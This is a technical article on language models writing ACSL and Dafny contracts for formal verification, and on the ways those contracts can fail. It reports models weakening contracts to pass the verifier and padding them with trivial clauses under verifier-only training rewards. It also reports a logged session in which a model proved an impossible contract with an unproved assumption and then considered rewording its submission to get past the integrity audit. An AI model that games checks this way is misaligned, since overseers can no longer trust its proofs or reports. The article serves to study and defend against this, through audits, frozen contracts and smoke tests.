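AutoACSL starts by turning the program into a code property graph. This is one graph that combines the program's syntax, the order in which statements can run, the way values flow from one variable to another, and the tests that decide whether each statement runs. From the graph, the tool extracts features for the prompt:

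- the arithmetic that each input goes through
- the expression behind each output, paired with the path condition under which the code produces it
- each loop's condition, the variables it changes and how it changes them
- the memory that the function reads and writes, and the pointers that may overlap
- in a recursive function, the argument that shrinks with each call

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with `array_average`, which adds up `size` integers and returns `sum / size`. When they asked only for a complete contract, the model wrote `requires size > 0` but left out any condition against overflow, and WP could not prove one of the obligations. AutoACSL's prompt identifies the addition and the division and includes a request for preconditions that prevent run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. With this prompt, the model added the missing bound.

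WP then checks the result. If it finds a syntax error or leaves an obligation unproved, AutoACSL sends the annotations back to the model with the error messages or the unproved obligations. The loop stops when WP proves everything, when a round makes no progress, or when AutoACSL runs out of attempts. Progress means fewer failed obligations or, if that number stays the same, more proved ones or fewer that end in "unknown" or a timeout. If WP can't fully prove any candidate, AutoACSL keeps the one with the largest share of proved obligations.

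Zhou and colleagues tested AutoACSL on 604 programs, 413 of them from CASP. Their main result is a 96% full-proof ratio with Gemini 3. That ratio covers only specifications without syntax errors, so the last column below multiplies it by the published ratio of such specifications to estimate the percentage of all programs that were fully proved.

| Model | No syntax errors | Of those, fully proved | Fully proved, of all programs |
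|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74% | 91% | 67% |

Grok 4.1 had a higher full-proof ratio than GPT-5.2, but it got fewer programs through. Gemini 3 did worst on programs that combined loops with pointers or several arrays, where its full-proof ratio fell to 77%.

### What a full-proof ratio measures

AutoACSL changes only the annotations, never the code. If the code violates the requirement, a sound verifier will not prove a contract that expresses the requirement correctly. So when AutoACSL reaches a full proof for a buggy program, the contract must be wrong or too weak to exclude the bug, but the full-proof ratio still counts the result as a success. Most of the 604 programs may well be correct, and many of the contracts may be good, but the 96% ratio doesn't measure either.

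Nothing else in the evaluation fills the gap. Zhou and colleagues had no written requirements to check against, and they did not use the contracts that come with CASP as references for comparison. They inspected a sample of outputs by hand but report no results from that inspection.

They do report the average number of proof obligations, which was 16 with Gemini 3, and suggest that a higher number may indicate more comprehensive specifications. The count is a poor indicator of this. For `max_of`, six of the eight main obligations come from the loop invariants and only two from the `ensures` clauses. Deleting the clause that makes the result an element of the array allows `return INT_MAX;` to satisfy the contract, yet the count drops only from eight to seven. Adding `ensures \result == \result` brings it back to eight. Adding the contradictory `requires n <= 0` leaves the count unchanged,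 because this function has no callers that would have to satisfy the precondition.

The prompt for preconditions instructs the model to prevent run-time errors by restricting the inputs, even when the user would prefer better code. If a program sometimes averages an empty list, `requires size > 0` makes the proof succeed, but the program still divides by zero. A precondition against overflow can even exclude inputs that the code handles correctly. For arithmetic inside loops, AutoACSL's prompt recommends a bound on every element. Suppose the model requires each element to be at most `INT_MAX / size`, which is 715,827,882 for three elements. The array [2000000000, 0, 0] breaks this precondition, although its sum fits in an `int` and the code averages it correctly. If another array's sum does overflow, the remedy may be a wider type for `sum`, which AutoACSL cannot introduce.

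Such preconditions are often right. An empty array has no largest element, so `n > 0` makes sense for `max_of`. But someone has to decide whether the function or its caller should handle an awkward input, and following the prompt always gives that job to the caller. A reviewer should check that every real caller can guarantee each `requires` clause.

A contract writer who concentrates on run-time errors can also leave out what the function is meant to do. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, asked the model DeepSeek-R1 to specify a function that takes three side lengths and returns a number from 1 to 4 for the type of triangle. Given only the source code, the model wrote postconditions that defined when each of the four results applies. The researchers then added a report from EVA, a Frama-C plug-in that estimates the values variables can take and warns of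 possible run-time errors. This time the model wrote three preconditions against overflow and a single postcondition, that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4, which the body `return 1;` would satisfy.

### The Maynooth comparison

At Maynooth University, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, compared five ways of annotating existing code. Three were language models, each with one attempt and no feedback. One was Frama-C's RTE plug-in, which adds checks for run-time errors. The last was a Python script that matches patterns in the syntax and fills in templates. They started with 506 files from CASP, dropped 151 that were empty or incomplete, and ran WP on annotated versions of the other 355 with four different solvers. The solver made little difference to the average scores. Those for Alt-Ergo, as the paper's summary gives them,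 were:

| Source of the annotations | Average proved share of obligations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE plug-in | 99% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95% | 149 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 83% | 134 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 177 |
| Rule-based script | 72% | 207 |

The labels for the RTE plug-in and the script are probably swapped. In the paper's detailed results, the script has the 115 runs, with at least 75% of the obligations proved in each, and the plug-in has the 207 runs, with as few as 30% proved in some. That assignment also makes more technical sense, because the plug-in adds a check wherever the code uses a pointer but doesn't add a precondition that the pointer is valid, so WP will often be unable to prove the check. The number of runs also differs between methods, so the averages cover different sets of files. The ranking of the five methods is therefore weak evidence about which one produces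 the best annotations.

The median is more informative because it was 100% for all five methods, meaning that WP proved every obligation in at least half of each method's runs. The RTE plug-in reached that median without writing any clause about what a function is for, so the same median can't show whether the models that tried to specify the function did it well. Beg and colleagues read the annotations and found that some, especially from the language models, were valid ACSL but trivially true or overly restrictive. They don't give a count, but they conclude that verification success alone doesn't measure how useful an annotation is.

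The script also shows how a contract can restate code without any understanding of it. When it finds an `if` with a `return` in each branch, it copies the condition and the two returned expressions into postconditions. Take a function that should return the larger of two integers but has its branches the wrong way round:

```c
/*@ ensures  (x > y) ==> \result == y;
    ensures !(x > y) ==> \result == x;
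*/
int larger(int x, int y)
{
  if (x > y) return y;
  else       return x;
}
```

These are the postconditions the script's rule produces, and WP should prove them easily. AutoACSL's prompt template calls for the same form, with each path condition implying its outcome. A language model can do better than copy, but the template doesn't encourage it to.

A contract copied from the code adds little, even when the code is correct. Granberry and colleagues describe a function that counts how many of five comparisons are true. DeepSeek-R1 specified the result as the sum of those same five comparisons, and Granberry and colleagues think the user might as well read the code. When they gave the model example inputs and outputs from PathCrawler, a Frama-C tool that generates tests, it instead listed the ranges of inputs that lead to each result. That version is logically equivalent but easier to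 compare with a requirement.

A contract derived from code can be useful if its form differs from that of the code. The contract of `max_of` describes the result without mentioning a loop, and the proof shows that the loop produces that result. If the code computed a minimum instead, a correct contract derived from it would say so in one line, and a reviewer would see the mistake at once. The proof guarantees that the contract describes the code accurately, but someone still has to read the contract to catch such a mistake.

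### The intended behaviour or the bug

A model that sees buggy code might specify what the programmer probably meant rather than what the code does. A proof attempt would then fail and reveal the bug. In *Specify What?*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024) tested GPT-4 on eight programs to which they had added typo-like mistakes. When the model could infer a program's purpose from its name or code, the contract usually followed that purpose. For a faulty triangle classifier, for example, the contract plainly did not match the code. But for a function that computes the edit distance between two strings, GPT-4's loop annotations followed the code instead of the purpose. GPT-4 also occasionally repaired the code, although the prompt had told it not to.

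GPT-4 did not always write a useful contract, even when it recognised a program's purpose. When given a correct binary search named `testme`, it explained that the program looks for an element in an array, but wrote a postcondition that allowed either 0 or 1 as the result. Renaming the function `Bsearch` noticeably improved the contract. For another program, Granberry and colleagues supplied two test cases in which all inputs happened to be 0 or 1, and GPT-4 wrote a precondition requiring both inputs to be 0 or 1.

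Their 2025 study tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programs, each in four versions: with or without a bug, and with or without a meaningful function name. The model wrote three specifications for each version, nearly 600 in all, and failed to identify the program's purpose in only 3 cases. For the buggy versions with meaningful names, its reasoning mentioned the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. It did much worse on famous but intricate algorithms (9 of 30), where it spent most of its reasoning working out what could be specified at all.

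In every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 stated that it would follow the code as given. One program was meant to recognise palindromes, but it began by comparing the first character with the null character that ends the string. The model called this code incorrect, then decided that its job was to annotate the code as it stood. When the researchers revised the prompt to mention that the code might contain bugs and to ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications moved closer to the intent. Granberry and colleagues claim in their introduction that the model almost always targeted the intended behaviour, but their detailed results support this only for the revised prompt.

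The two studies differ on the default case, with GPT-4 leaning towards the intent and DeepSeek-R1 towards the code. Both studies are small and rely on qualitative judgements, and both models are now old. Granberry and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias in the second study. The effect of the instruction is probably the most durable finding, because the choice between describing the code and describing its purpose is part of the task, however capable the model is.

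These experiments also had no feedback loop that pushed the model toward a full proof. In AutoACSL's setting, a model that writes a contract for what a buggy program was meant to do gets back a failed proof obligation and a request for better annotations. It can't fix the code, so it can get a full proof only by writing a contract that the buggy code satisfies. For the faulty `max_of`, changing `a[i] <= \result` to `a[i] >= \result`, with matching invariants, would allow a full proof.

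An overseer who has only the code can reduce this danger by asking for a contract that states the intended behaviour, and a separate list of suspected bugs, before anyone runs WP. The overseer should keep that first contract. If WP later accepts a different one, comparing their `requires`, `assigns` and `ensures` clauses will show what changed to make the proof succeed.

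## How contracts weaken during proof repair and training

An unproved obligation can mean that the code has a bug, that a loop invariant is missing, or that the contract is too strong. A model that receives the failure can fix the code, add an invariant or weaken the contract, and if the next run succeeds, WP reports the same result whichever change the model made. Weakening the contract is often easiest, because deleting a postcondition removes its obligation whatever the cause of the failure, while fixing the code takes some understanding of what went wrong.

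### Three repair rounds on `max_of`

Suppose a model writes `max_of` with the full contract but starts the running maximum at 0 instead of at the first element:

```c
int m = 0;
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
    loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
    loop assigns i, m;
    loop variant n - i;
*/
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
  if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
return m;
```

For the array [-5, -3], this returns 0. WP proves that no element exceeds the result, but it can't prove that the result is in the array. The correct loop would fail at the same obligation if its third invariant were missing, so the failure alone doesn't show that the code is wrong.

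In the first round, the model treats the problem as a missing invariant and adds the one from the correct version: `m` is among the first `i` elements. WP can't prove this at the loop's entry, where `i` is 0 and there are no such elements. In the second round, the model relaxes the invariant to "`m` is 0 or is among the first `i` elements". That is true of the code, and WP proves it. But when the loop ends, `m` may still be 0 without being in the array, so the postcondition remains unproved.

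In the third round, any one of these edits should make the proof succeed:

- Start with `m = a[0]` and `i = 1`, and restore the stricter invariants. The bug is gone, and the full contract holds.
- Relax the postcondition to match the invariant: `ensures \result == 0 || \exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == \result;`
- Add `requires \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] >= 0;`. Now `m` can be 0 at the end only if every element is 0, so the result is always an element.

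After either of the last two edits, the function still returns 0 for [-5, -3]. The relaxed postcondition permits that answer, while the new precondition rules out that array. The new precondition is probably harder to notice, because it leaves both `ensures` clauses unchanged.

### Diagnosis before repair in VeriGen-C

Wang and colleagues designed VeriGen-C, the source of the 298 proved functions, to stop repair from weakening contracts in this way. The system makes three model calls to write the C code, the loop annotations and the function contract. It prompts the model to keep whatever the proof will need in named variables, such as a counter or a flag, so that the invariants and the contract can refer to them. This can determine whether a proof succeeds. WP proved 10 of 19 obligations for a search that moved a pointer through the array and returned from inside the loop, but all 24 for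 a version with an index and a result variable.

If WP doesn't accept VeriGen-C's first attempt, another model call diagnoses the failure, and fixed rules determine what the model may change. Syntax errors and unproved obligations go to specification repair, which edits the annotations but not the C code and is limited to five attempts. After at least two of these attempts, the model may rewrite the code and contract together up to three times, but only if there is evidence that the code's structure is blocking the proof.

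Neither specification repair nor joint repair is meant to fix an ordinary bug such as `m = 0`. Specification repair can't change the code, and joint repair may change it only to make the proof easier. Specification repair may also change a postcondition diagnosed as too strong, as long as the content of the request is preserved. So when the code is wrong, repair may weaken the contract to fit it, and VeriGen-C relies on a final check to catch this.

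That check compares each proved contract with the original request. Fixed rules first reject contracts that have no clause about the task. A model then splits the request into clauses and marks each one as covered, missing, contradictory or ambiguous, citing the matching ACSL. Fixed rules turn these marks into one of six verdicts. The table's examples use the request "return the largest element, or 0 if the array is empty".

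| Verdict | Meaning | What such a contract might guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Covers every task-specific property in the request | The largest element, and 0 for an empty array |
| Core | Covers the main relation between input and output | The largest element of a nonempty array |
| Slice | Covers at least one branch or direction | A result that no element exceeds |
| Shell-only | Has only safety, frame, null-pointer, range or shape clauses | A result between `INT_MIN` and `INT_MAX` |
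| Inconsistent | Contradicts the request for some valid input | The smallest element |
| Unclear | Gives the check no reliable match with the request | A relation defined by an unexplained helper |

The check accepts full, core and slice contracts. VeriGen-C doesn't send rejected contracts back for repair. If it did, the model could adjust them to satisfy the check, just as it adjusts contracts to satisfy WP.

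With GPT-5.4 as the model, WP proved 298 of 435 tasks, and the check accepted 247 of those. To validate the check, one auditor with experience of ACSL and Frama-C labelled all 298 contracts without seeing the check's verdicts. The check's label matched the auditor's for 289 contracts, and its decision to accept or reject matched for 290. In the nine label disagreements, the check had accepted four contradictory contracts, rejected four slices, and labelled one full contract a slice.

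The four contradictory contracts are the most worrying. If a contract contradicts the request for some valid input and WP proves that the code meets the contract, then the code gives a wrong answer for that input. So if the auditor was right, the check accepted wrong code in all four cases. Four out of 247 is still a low error rate for this kind of filter, although it depends on one person's judgement.

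The larger weakness is that the published totals count slices together with core and full contracts. The buggy `max_of` that starts at 0 meets the slice in the table, so it could count as a success. Wang and colleagues describe an accepted slice as a non-vacuous part of a specification, not a complete one, and "requirement-aligned" means only that. They also ran WP with the `real` setting, so any floating-point proofs among the 298 do not account for rounding.

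### What happened without the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues tested how much the diagnosis mattered by switching it off and sending every failed attempt straight to joint rewriting of code and contract. They kept the model, the verifier settings and the first-draft instructions the same. HumanEval-X contains short programming exercises, FM-Bench contains function descriptions that already resemble specifications, and LiveCodeBench Lite contains programming contest problems.

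| Benchmark (tasks) | VeriGen-C: proved | Aligned | Shell-only | No diagnosis: proved | Aligned | Shell-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (164) | 95 | 73 | 9 | 80 | 39 | 36 |
| FM-Bench (70) | 61 | 56 | 0 | 58 | 9 | 46 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite (201) | 142 | 118 | 8 | 128 | 54 | 58 |
| Total (435) | 298 | 247 | 17 | 266 | 102 | 140 |

Without the diagnosis, shell-only contracts made up 45.0%, 79.3% and 45.3% of the proofs on the three benchmarks. The total number of proofs fell by only about a tenth, but the number of aligned proofs fell by more than half. Someone who tracked only the proof rate would have noticed a slight decline but missed that most proved contracts had nothing to do with the task.

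The FM-Bench result is the most striking, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In the main run, 48 of the 61 FM-Bench proofs succeeded before any repair. The check rejected only 5 of the 61, so at least 43 contracts were both aligned and proved at the first attempt. The run without diagnosis generated its first drafts in the same way, and repair should not have changed drafts that had already passed, yet this run produced only 9 aligned contracts. Model outputs vary from run to run, but probably not by that much, so the two runs may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe. The results on the other two benchmarks don't have this inconsistency and show an effect in the same direction.

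The experiment also made two changes at once, removing the diagnosis and letting the model edit the code and the contract together from the first failure on, so it can't show which did more harm. Weak contracts also appear without repair. When GPT-5.4 wrote code and contract in a single attempt, 4 of its 13 proofs on HumanEval-X and 8 of its 21 on LiveCodeBench Lite were shell-only.

Even with the diagnosis in place, the share of empty, or shell-only, contracts varied widely between models. Wang and colleagues ran the full system on HumanEval-X with four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proved the most tasks, 124, but 47 of its contracts (37.9%) were shell-only, which left 77 aligned. GPT-5.4 proved 95 and had 73 aligned, so Gemini's lead fell from 29 proved tasks to 4 aligned ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 also had high shell-only shares, 34.4% and 31.2%, against 9.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4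 was the system's default model, so the prompts may suit it best.

### Acceptance as a training reward

Weakening a contract in a repair loop affects one function, but training can make a model more likely to write weak contracts in general. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the answer, a weak contract that passes scores the same as a strong one that passes, and higher than a strong one that fails.

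Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed the result. They trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier and with `requires` and `ensures` clauses much like those of ACSL. The models first learned from 3,000 examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with one of two rewards. One reward was for output that compiled and that Dafny could verify. The other added a bonus if the new contract was at least as strong as a reference contract, meaning that its precondition demanded no more and its postcondition guaranteed no less. These are the results for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 512 held-out programs:

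| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the share of programs that verified by almost 30 percentage points, but the share with strong contracts by only 3, so most of the additional verified programs had contracts weaker than the reference. With the strength bonus, the model verified somewhat fewer programs, but far more of its contracts were strong.

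Yan and colleagues found that the model dropped clauses it couldn't prove and replaced them with trivial ones. In one case, it gave the constructor of a game board a long list of postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `500 <= 5000`. In another, it ended a condition with `|| true`, which makes any condition hold. A subtler example is a program that searches a grid for the letter "p" and returns its position. The reference contract guaranteed that the returned cell contained a "p". The model trained on verification alone wrote a shell-only contract, which guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and less than the grid's size.

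One response, used in *SpecRL* (2026), is to give no reward for trivial clauses such as `ensures true`. Otherwise, a vacuous annotation that verifies can outscore a meaningful one that fails. This removes the crudest shortcuts but still lets weak contracts through. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a smaller model that they had trained with the strength bonus, and classified 4 as trivial, 51 as unverifiable and 60 as weak. Some of the 60 may not be weak, since the category includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed to parse. Trivial contracts may also be more common without the bonus, which had discouraged them. Even so, a filter for trivial clauses would have missed most of the contracts in this sample that verified but guaranteed too little.

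The reference contracts are a modest standard, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them from the code and revised them for up to ten rounds until Dafny accepted them. They may have weakened during those revisions too. The percentages are for Dafny and fairly small models, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in C. The incentive should be the same there, because the rule of consequence applies equally to ACSL contracts.

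### Freezing the contract

A stricter remedy is to forbid the model to change the contract. *CAPRI* (2026) does this for Isabelle, a proof assistant that people use to state and prove theorems. A model that has to repair a broken proof could instead weaken the theorem or add the desired conclusion as an assumption, and Isabelle would accept either. *CAPRI* therefore requires both that Isabelle accept the proof and that a separate program confirm the model changed only the text it was allowed to edit.

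Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used the same separation in training. They trained models on Dafny programs and on Python programs checked with the verifier Nagini. Each task comes with a fixed contract. In one version, the model gets correct code and writes the missing proof annotations, and in the other it writes the code as well. The model has up to 20 turns to call the verifier and read the error reports, and it can submit any number of times.

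Part of the score is an obligation ratio, which gives credit for partial proofs. Before the model starts, Ma and colleagues count how many obligations of each kind the task involves. The kinds are postconditions, preconditions at calls, safety, loop invariants and termination. Write N for the number of one kind and e for the number of failures of that kind in a submission. The proved share r of that kind and the ratio Ω are then:

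> r = max(0, N − e) / N
>
> Ω = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w), over all kinds with N > 0

The weights w depend on the task. When the model writes the code, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions, one of them unproved, and four preconditions at calls, all proved. Then Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67.

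Fixing the counts in advance stops a model from raising its score by adding easy obligations, such as the invariant "true". It could do so if the score were the proved share of whatever obligations the submission contained. AutoACSL uses a share of that kind to choose between failed candidates. Under the rule used by Ma and colleagues, extra annotations raise the score only if they help prove the original obligations.

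An integrity audit then overrides the verifier. It compares the contract in the submission with the original, clause by clause. Formatting and comments don't matter, but a dropped, weakened or added clause fails the audit. A second part, the proof check, searches for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof. The score s of a submission is:

> s = Ω − 1 (if the contract has changed) − 3 (if the proof check fails) + 2 (if the verifier accepts and neither problem occurs)

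Under the paper's printed formula, a proof gets no bonus only when the proof check fails, but in the text and the logged scores, a proof of an altered contract also gets none. In one logged session, the task was to annotate a Dafny method that collects the even numbers in an array. The session contains an honest partial proof, a full proof and a proof of an altered contract.

| Submission | Verifier | Ω | Score | Reward if only the verifier counted |
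|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial proof, contract intact | fails | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Full proof, contract intact | accepts | 1.0 | 1.0 + 2 = 3.0 | 1 |
| Nearly empty program, contract gone | accepts | 0.4 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 1 |

A reward based only on the verifier would have counted the empty program as a complete success, but the audit scored that program below the genuine but unfinished proof.

The same scoring applies to the third repair round of `max_of`, with its two postconditions as the fixed obligations. If the model submits the buggy code with the contract intact, one postcondition fails and the score is 0.5. Fixing the bug raises the score to 3.0. Relaxing the postcondition or adding a precondition makes the verifier accept the code, but the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Leaving the failure visible therefore scores higher than hiding it. Ma and colleagues describe altered contracts as ranking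 below every honest attempt, but an honest attempt that proves nothing ties with them at 0.

Only the best submission of a session counts, apart from small deductions for things like resubmitting an unchanged program. A model that alters the contract on one turn and succeeds without altering it on a later one still gets 3.0, as happened in the session above. The penalty for altering the contract affects the session's score only when the model submits nothing better.

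### Results with the audit, and the missing comparison

Ma and colleagues measured the share of held-out tasks that pass both the verifier and the audit. For a 35-billion-parameter model that had to write both code and proof, training raised this share from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. With a pass-or-fail reward instead of the graded score, the share reached 71.0% on DafnyBench.

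Every reported training run includes the audit. Even the pass-or-fail reward is given only for sound proofs, so its lower result shows the benefit of partial credit, not the effect of the audit. The closest comparison to an unprotected run is Re:Form's model trained on verification alone, but that model wrote the contract itself. These two studies therefore don't show how often a model given a fixed contract would have learned to alter it if doing so had been rewarded.

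Early in training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the size of the model, although the instructions prohibited changing the contract. For the largest model, the rate later fell to nearly zero. These rates are only a rough measure of how often models tried to cheat, because the audit also rejects changes to the code when the task is to write annotations. In the session above, it rejected a first submission that had only turned a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop.

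The audit's comparison of contracts gives a definite answer because the original is on file. Its search for unproved assumptions is only as good as its list of suspicious constructs, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Their lists cover the languages in their experiments, so C would need its own. For Frama-C, that list would have to include axioms, `admit` clauses, contracts of functions without bodies, preprocessor-dependent code, and command-line options.

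In a C project, the contract of each function that outside code will call needs to be frozen, along with every definition the contract uses. A model that could redefine a helper predicate such as `is_max` could change the contract's meaning without editing its text. The model can be allowed to change loop invariants, variants and assertions, because WP has to prove them. It can also be allowed to change the contracts of inner functions it writes itself, provided that those functions have bodies and WP verifies both them and their callers. If an inner contract is too weak, the proof of the frozen outer contract should fail.

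### When the frozen contract is wrong

Freezing guarantees that the contract WP proves is the one someone approved. It doesn't make that contract correct, and it blocks changes that would improve it. For example, if the user forgot about overflow, adding a bound to the precondition may be the right fix, and the model needs a way to propose the bound to a person instead of adding it itself.

In one of the logged sessions, the model could take actions such as verifying, running and submitting a program, but it could not report that the contract was impossible. The contract, which came from the benchmark, required a method to return a natural number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2. No such number exists for 4 and 8, since 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. The model worked this out and then used an unproved assumption to complete the proof. Dafny accepted the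 program, and the audit reduced the score to −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a different wording would get past the check. A model that never submitted anything would have scored −1.5.

A task can be checked for impossible requirements before work on it starts. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) translates a task's description and its tests separately into Lean and tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. For an ACSL contract, proving that one known correct solution meets it, as in Sevenhuijsen and colleagues' experiments, shows that the contract can be satisfied.

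A frozen contract that is too weak gives no such warning, because correct and incorrect programs both pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes what a model can learn from such a contract when, as here too, the reward comes from Dafny's verifier. The model's answers soon became short and repetitive, and some earned the reward without containing the intended algorithm. In one pattern, the file already included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model returned that function's result. The verifier's result was correct, because the contract allowed these answers. An audit that compared the final contract with the original would also have found no problem.

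The same thing can happen when the target is correct but covers only part of the request. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents had to rebuild a table component as a reusable library. The results were measured with 222 accurate tests of the component's behaviour, none of which checked whether the agents had built a library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In another twelve runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked but not read their source code, and eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the twelve, at least one of four major functions worked only inside a demonstration app, while the library's version was missing or unused.

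## Finding contracts that say nothing

A prover can find many vacuous contracts without knowing what the user asked for, because it can check the annotations alone for contradictory assumptions and for postconditions that always hold. WP has a built-in search for contradictions, but a reviewer has to write the postcondition test by hand, which takes only a few lines.

### Proofs of false claims

Blanchard and colleagues, who built the search for contradictions into WP, wrote a set of small C programs that WP proves even though their contracts are plainly wrong. In the shortest, a function `f` returns its argument `x` unchanged. Its contract has two preconditions, `x < 0` and `x > 0`, and promises a result of 42. WP reports `Proved goals: 3 / 3`. No number is both negative and positive, so there is no legal call for which the function could return anything other than 42. In another program,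 a single precondition clashes with an axiom:

```c
/*@ axiomatic Ax {
      logic integer A reads \nothing;
      axiom Positive: A >= 0;
    } */

/*@ requires A < 0;
    ensures \result == 42; */
int g(void) { return 0; }
```

In a real project, the axiom could be in a header that the reviewer never opens. The table also includes two cases where the contradiction arises later in the code: the external function `incr`, and the loop that never ends (with its test corrected to `x >= 0` and WP's termination check switched off).

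| Contradiction | False claim that WP proves | Point that no legal execution reaches |
|---|---|---|
| `requires x < 0` and `requires x > 0` | `return x;` returns 42 | the function's entry |
| axiom `A >= 0` and `requires A < 0` | `return 0;` returns 42 | the function's entry |
| `incr` adds 1 to a variable, but its frame clause is `assigns \nothing` | a caller that increments 0 returns 42 | the code after the call |
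| the loop invariant is `x >= 0`, but the loop ends only when `x < 0` | `return 42;` returns 0 | the `return` after the loop |

A contradiction can also affect only part of a contract. An ACSL contract can have separate cases, called behaviors, each with an `assumes` clause that states when it applies. If a function requires `x < 0` and one behavior assumes `x > 0`, that behavior never applies, and WP will prove any postcondition listed under it. A reader who skims the contract may think it covers an extra case.

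People also write contradictory annotations by mistake. *Admit and check annotations in ACSL* (Maroneze, 2021) describes a beginner's attempt at a function that returns an arbitrary integer between `min` and `max`. The function declares a variable without initializing it, then uses `admit` to assume that the variable is initialized and lies in the range. Because the variable is not initialized, the annotation amounts to `admit \false`, and every later claim holds vacuously.

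### How a smoke test works

The option `-wp-smoke-tests`, which is off by default, makes WP search for such contradictions. At selected points in the program, WP adds the goal "false". It then carries this goal backwards to the function's entry like any other, collecting the assumptions on the way. For `max_of` with the extra precondition `n <= 0`, the test at the entry is:

> n > 0 ⇒ the n elements are readable ⇒ n ≤ 0 ⇒ false

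This implication holds for all inputs only if no input satisfies every assumption in it. So if a prover proves it, no execution that respects the annotations reaches that point. WP therefore prints "Failed" when the proof succeeds. For the function `f` above, the summary changes from `3 / 3` to `Proved goals: 3 / 4`, with `Smoke Tests: 0 / 1` below it. According to Frama-C's WP manual, the contradictory precondition also gets the status "False if reachable".

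The added goal has to be a `check`, not an `assert`. WP assumes an `assert` holds when proving every later goal, so `assert \false` would make all of them provable and introduce the fault the test is meant to detect. A `check` has no effect on other goals, which is why Maroneze recommends it for debugging proofs and why a reviewer can also write `//@ check \false;` anywhere in the code as a smoke test.

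WP does not test every statement, because most smoke tests on large programs run until the prover times out, and redundant ones waste that time. An ordinary assignment cannot introduce a contradiction. If execution can reach it, execution can also reach the next statement, so one test covers a whole run of assignments. A branch's condition may contradict what came before, and a call may introduce a contradiction because WP assumes the called function's postcondition. WP therefore tests the entry of each function, each loop, the start of each branch and the point after each call, unless other tests already cover that point. Finding the smallest sufficient set would take a lot of computation, so Blanchard and colleagues use simple local rules and accept a few redundant tests. According to OCaml's *package frama-c*, which documents Frama-C's code, only assignments, returns and calls get a reachability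 test.

The tests inside the body can catch preconditions that are satisfiable but far too strong. Suppose a model adds `requires n == 1` to `max_of`. Arrays of length 1 exist, so the test at the entry passes. But the loop body never runs, so the test at `m = a[i]` should fail. With `requires n <= 2`, the loop can run once, so all the code is reachable and no smoke test fails, but the function has no guarantee for longer arrays.

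A failed test can also show that the code handles an input the contract excludes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a function that returns 42 for a null pointer, under a contract that requires a valid pointer. If `max_of` began with `if (n <= 0) return 0;` under the usual `requires n > 0`, the test in that branch would fail. The contract is consistent and the proof is correct, but somebody should ask whether the user wanted the function to accept empty arrays.

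Some unreachable code is deliberate, such as a defensive check for division by zero in a function whose precondition already excludes zero. The author can mark it with `assert \false`. WP then has to prove that execution never reaches that point, and it omits the smoke test there. An untrusted author could use the same annotation to suppress a test that would have exposed a contradiction, because the contradiction makes `assert \false` provable. A reviewer should therefore search for these annotations and find the reason for each. The reviewer should also check the command line for options such as `-wp-no-smoke-dead-code`, which switch off a category of tests.

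### Why a passed test leaves the question open

The goal of a smoke test is "false", so the solver looks for values that satisfy all the assumptions together. The assumptions are contradictory if it returns UNSAT and consistent if it returns SAT. UNKNOWN means the solver gave up, so they could be either. WP prints "Passed" whenever no prover has proved "false", even if every prover ran out of time, which is why Blanchard and colleagues call the procedure a test instead of a proof.

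The following precondition shows how a contradiction can slip through:

```c
requires x > 0 && y > 0 && z > 0;
requires x*x*x + y*y*y == z*z*z;
```

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no integers satisfy both lines, so the contract is vacuous. A solver is unlikely to derive that contradiction in two seconds. But if it can't, it usually can't use the contradiction to prove a wrong postcondition either, so the postcondition would probably remain unproved.

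That protection is weaker when the assumptions contain quantifiers. For example, two axioms might state that f(x) > x and f(x) < x for every x. Solvers often apply such axioms only when they find a matching term, such as f(3). The goal "false" contains no such term, so the smoke test can pass despite the contradiction, while a wrong postcondition that mentions f(3) can supply the term and be proved. Running several solvers and raising the time limit with `-wp-smoke-timeout` makes the test less likely to miss a contradiction. A reviewer can also place a `check \false` after code that uses f.

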